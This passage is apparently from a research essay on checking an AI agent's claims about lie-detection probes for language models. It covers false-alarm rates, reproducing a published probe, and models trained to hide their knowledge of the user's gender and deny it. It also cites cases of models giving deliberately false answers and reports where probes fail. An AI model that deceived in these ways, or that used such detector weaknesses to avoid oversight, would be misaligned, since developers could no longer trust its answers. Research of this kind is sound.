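Someone should also set the false-alarm rate in advance, because it can determine whether a probe looks useful. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a probe with an AUROC of 0.979, meaning a random deceptive case almost always scores higher than a random honest one. The probe caught 56.8% of falsification cases when allowed to wrongly flag up to 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when the limit was 1%.

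Suppose the corrected code gives 80% for the new probe instead of 95%. The expert now knows the percentage is right for the scores and labels the program received, but not whether those scores and labels are right.

**Reproducing a published probe** tests the set-up that produces the scores, including layer choice and data loading. The published 96% would be a bad target because an agent that copied the released code would match it, while one that followed the paper's description would miss it by about 23 points and look incompetent. The metric tests must therefore also be run on the published code, and the corrected figure used as the target.

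Suppose the agent comes within two points of that figure, and the published probe then catches 77% of the deceptive replies in the agent's own data. The set-up appears to work. But with 500 deceptive replies, the difference between 77% and the new probe's 80% could easily be chance, so there is no good evidence that the new probe is better.

An agent running on another company's model writes a second implementation from only a one-page description. The two programs give every reply the same score, apart from rounding, but label different replies as deceptive. The first counts all 500 replies given after an instruction to lie. The second also checks whether the answer is false, so it leaves out the 50 replies that were true.

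The probe flags 355 of the 450 false answers (79%) and 45 of the 50 true ones (90%). The headline figure hardly changes, but because the probe flags true answers at an even higher rate, it is probably responding to the instruction to lie rather than to the lie itself. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) gives another reason to suspect this. Across 2,000 deception probes, the design of the system prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, far more than the training data or the choice of layer.

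At this point, the expert can trust the calculation and knows exactly what it counts. But nobody yet knows whether the probe would detect a lie the model wasn't instructed to tell.

**A model with planted deception** can test that, because training has put the behaviour into its weights. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 such models from two versions of Qwen. Some act as if they know that the user is a woman but deny it when asked. When asked to translate a sentence into French, such a model writes "I was very pleased" in the feminine form. To measure false alarms, the researchers also asked control questions that the models answer honestly, such as whether they know the user's age.

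The 2025 probe did little better than guessing on these models. Its median balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies it caught and the share of honest replies it passed) fell from 0.85 on instructed lies to 0.52. If it still flagged 1% of honest replies, it would catch only about 5% of lies. A new probe that reads the model's activity as it answers the question "did you lie?" scored 0.65.

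Cooney and colleagues then used instructions to give the same secret about the user's gender to a model that had not been trained to keep it. The 2025 probe was no better than chance on this model either, so it fails on this kind of lie whether the lie comes from training or instructions. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85, which suggests that its weaker results on the planted models came from the training.

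Both sides of the earlier argument could cite this result. An ordinary experiment exposed the failure, as Carlsmith would expect. But good performance on one checkable kind of lie poorly predicted performance on another, which is what worries Bowkis and colleagues.

Suppose the agent's probe catches 40% of the planted lies and flags 1% of the honest control answers. The probe must then be detecting something besides an instruction in the conversation. The agent now has to replace its 95% figure with 80% for instructed lies and 40% for planted ones.

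Even the 40% figure is valid only if the planted models were really lying. A model lies only if it believes the opposite of what it says, but training can instead teach it to repeat a false sentence or to believe it. Cooney and colleagues kept only the cases in which the model's written reasoning showed the belief. This is partly circular, since the researchers need a working lie detector to build the test. A monitor that read the reasoning did best, with 0.82, partly because the cases were selected this way. The AuditBench team did not check what its models believed, so that benchmark is a sounder test of methods that search for behaviour than of lie detectors.

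### What the expert still has to decide

Rerunning an experiment's code cannot settle whether the experiment measures deception. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) focus on strategic deception, which means systematically trying to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. They give the example of a dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may not be trying to influence what Alice believes.

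Instructions to lie create other ambiguities. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was told to play a guard hiding a security breach from the president, it answered with stage directions about its posture, as though writing fiction. When told that it was Qwen, Gemini maintained this so firmly that Smith and colleagues think the prompt may have changed its belief, in which case the false answer was not a lie. Gemma 3 27B gave a wrong answer to a question about viruses after a user said that the right one would help build a bioweapon. It then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan, which makes it unclear whether it meant to deceive the user.

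An expert has to read a sample of the replies and decide which of these descriptions fits. It can help to change the situation, for example by making the listener openly sceptical, and see whether the model adapts. The labels need checking too. When Cooney and colleagues used a model to recheck a published set of supposed lies about hazardous science, its verdict differed from the label for 34% of them, and for 13% of the answers marked honest. Some of the model's verdicts may be wrong, but the labels are clearly too doubtful to accept without checking.

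Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't yet have examples they can confidently call strategic deception. A detector trained on simpler cases might work on strategic deception, but nobody can test that yet. Planted models don't provide the missing examples either, and results from planted behaviour may not carry over to natural behaviour.

The expert must also decide whether the conclusion follows. Suppose the agent writes that developers can use its probe to detect when a model is deceiving them. If one reply in 1,000 is deceptive, and the probe catches 80% of deceptive replies and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, then 1,000 replies produce on average 0.8 correct flags and 10 false ones. Only about 7% of flagged replies are deceptive, or about 4% if the probe catches 40% of deceptive replies. The probe may still be useful for choosing which conversations to read, but it can't support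 a claim such as "this model has no hidden goal". Cooney and colleagues consider all current detectors far too unreliable for such claims.

### The hours saved

Suppose a full expert review of such a claim takes 20 hours: 14 to check the code, data and logs, 4 to assess whether the experiment measures deception, and 2 to assess whether the conclusion follows. The table gives illustrative human hours for the four checks if a laboratory uses them on 40 probe claims.

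| Check | Set-up | Per claim | Average over 40 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of the metric code | 6 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Published probe | 10 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| Second implementation | 4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Models with planted deception | 60 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| Total | 80 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

If half of the claims fail a check and go back to the agent, and the expert spends six hours on each of the others, the earlier cost formula gives

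80/40 + 1 + 0.5 × 6 = 6 hours per claim

instead of 20. The checks break even at five claims. For a single claim that passes, they would take 87 hours, most of it spent on building the planted models, so a laboratory with only one probe to test should borrow existing models or skip that check. The saving is also somewhat overstated, because an expert doing a full review would stop early on an obviously broken experiment.

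Half of the six hours is spent on judgement about deception and the conclusion, which faster checks can't reduce. Better agents might increase it, because if every claim passed the checks, the average would rise to nine hours, six of them judgement. These hours also cover only the work on each claim separately. If the 20 surviving probes all learned from instructed lies, someone still has to work out how much the other 19 add to the first.
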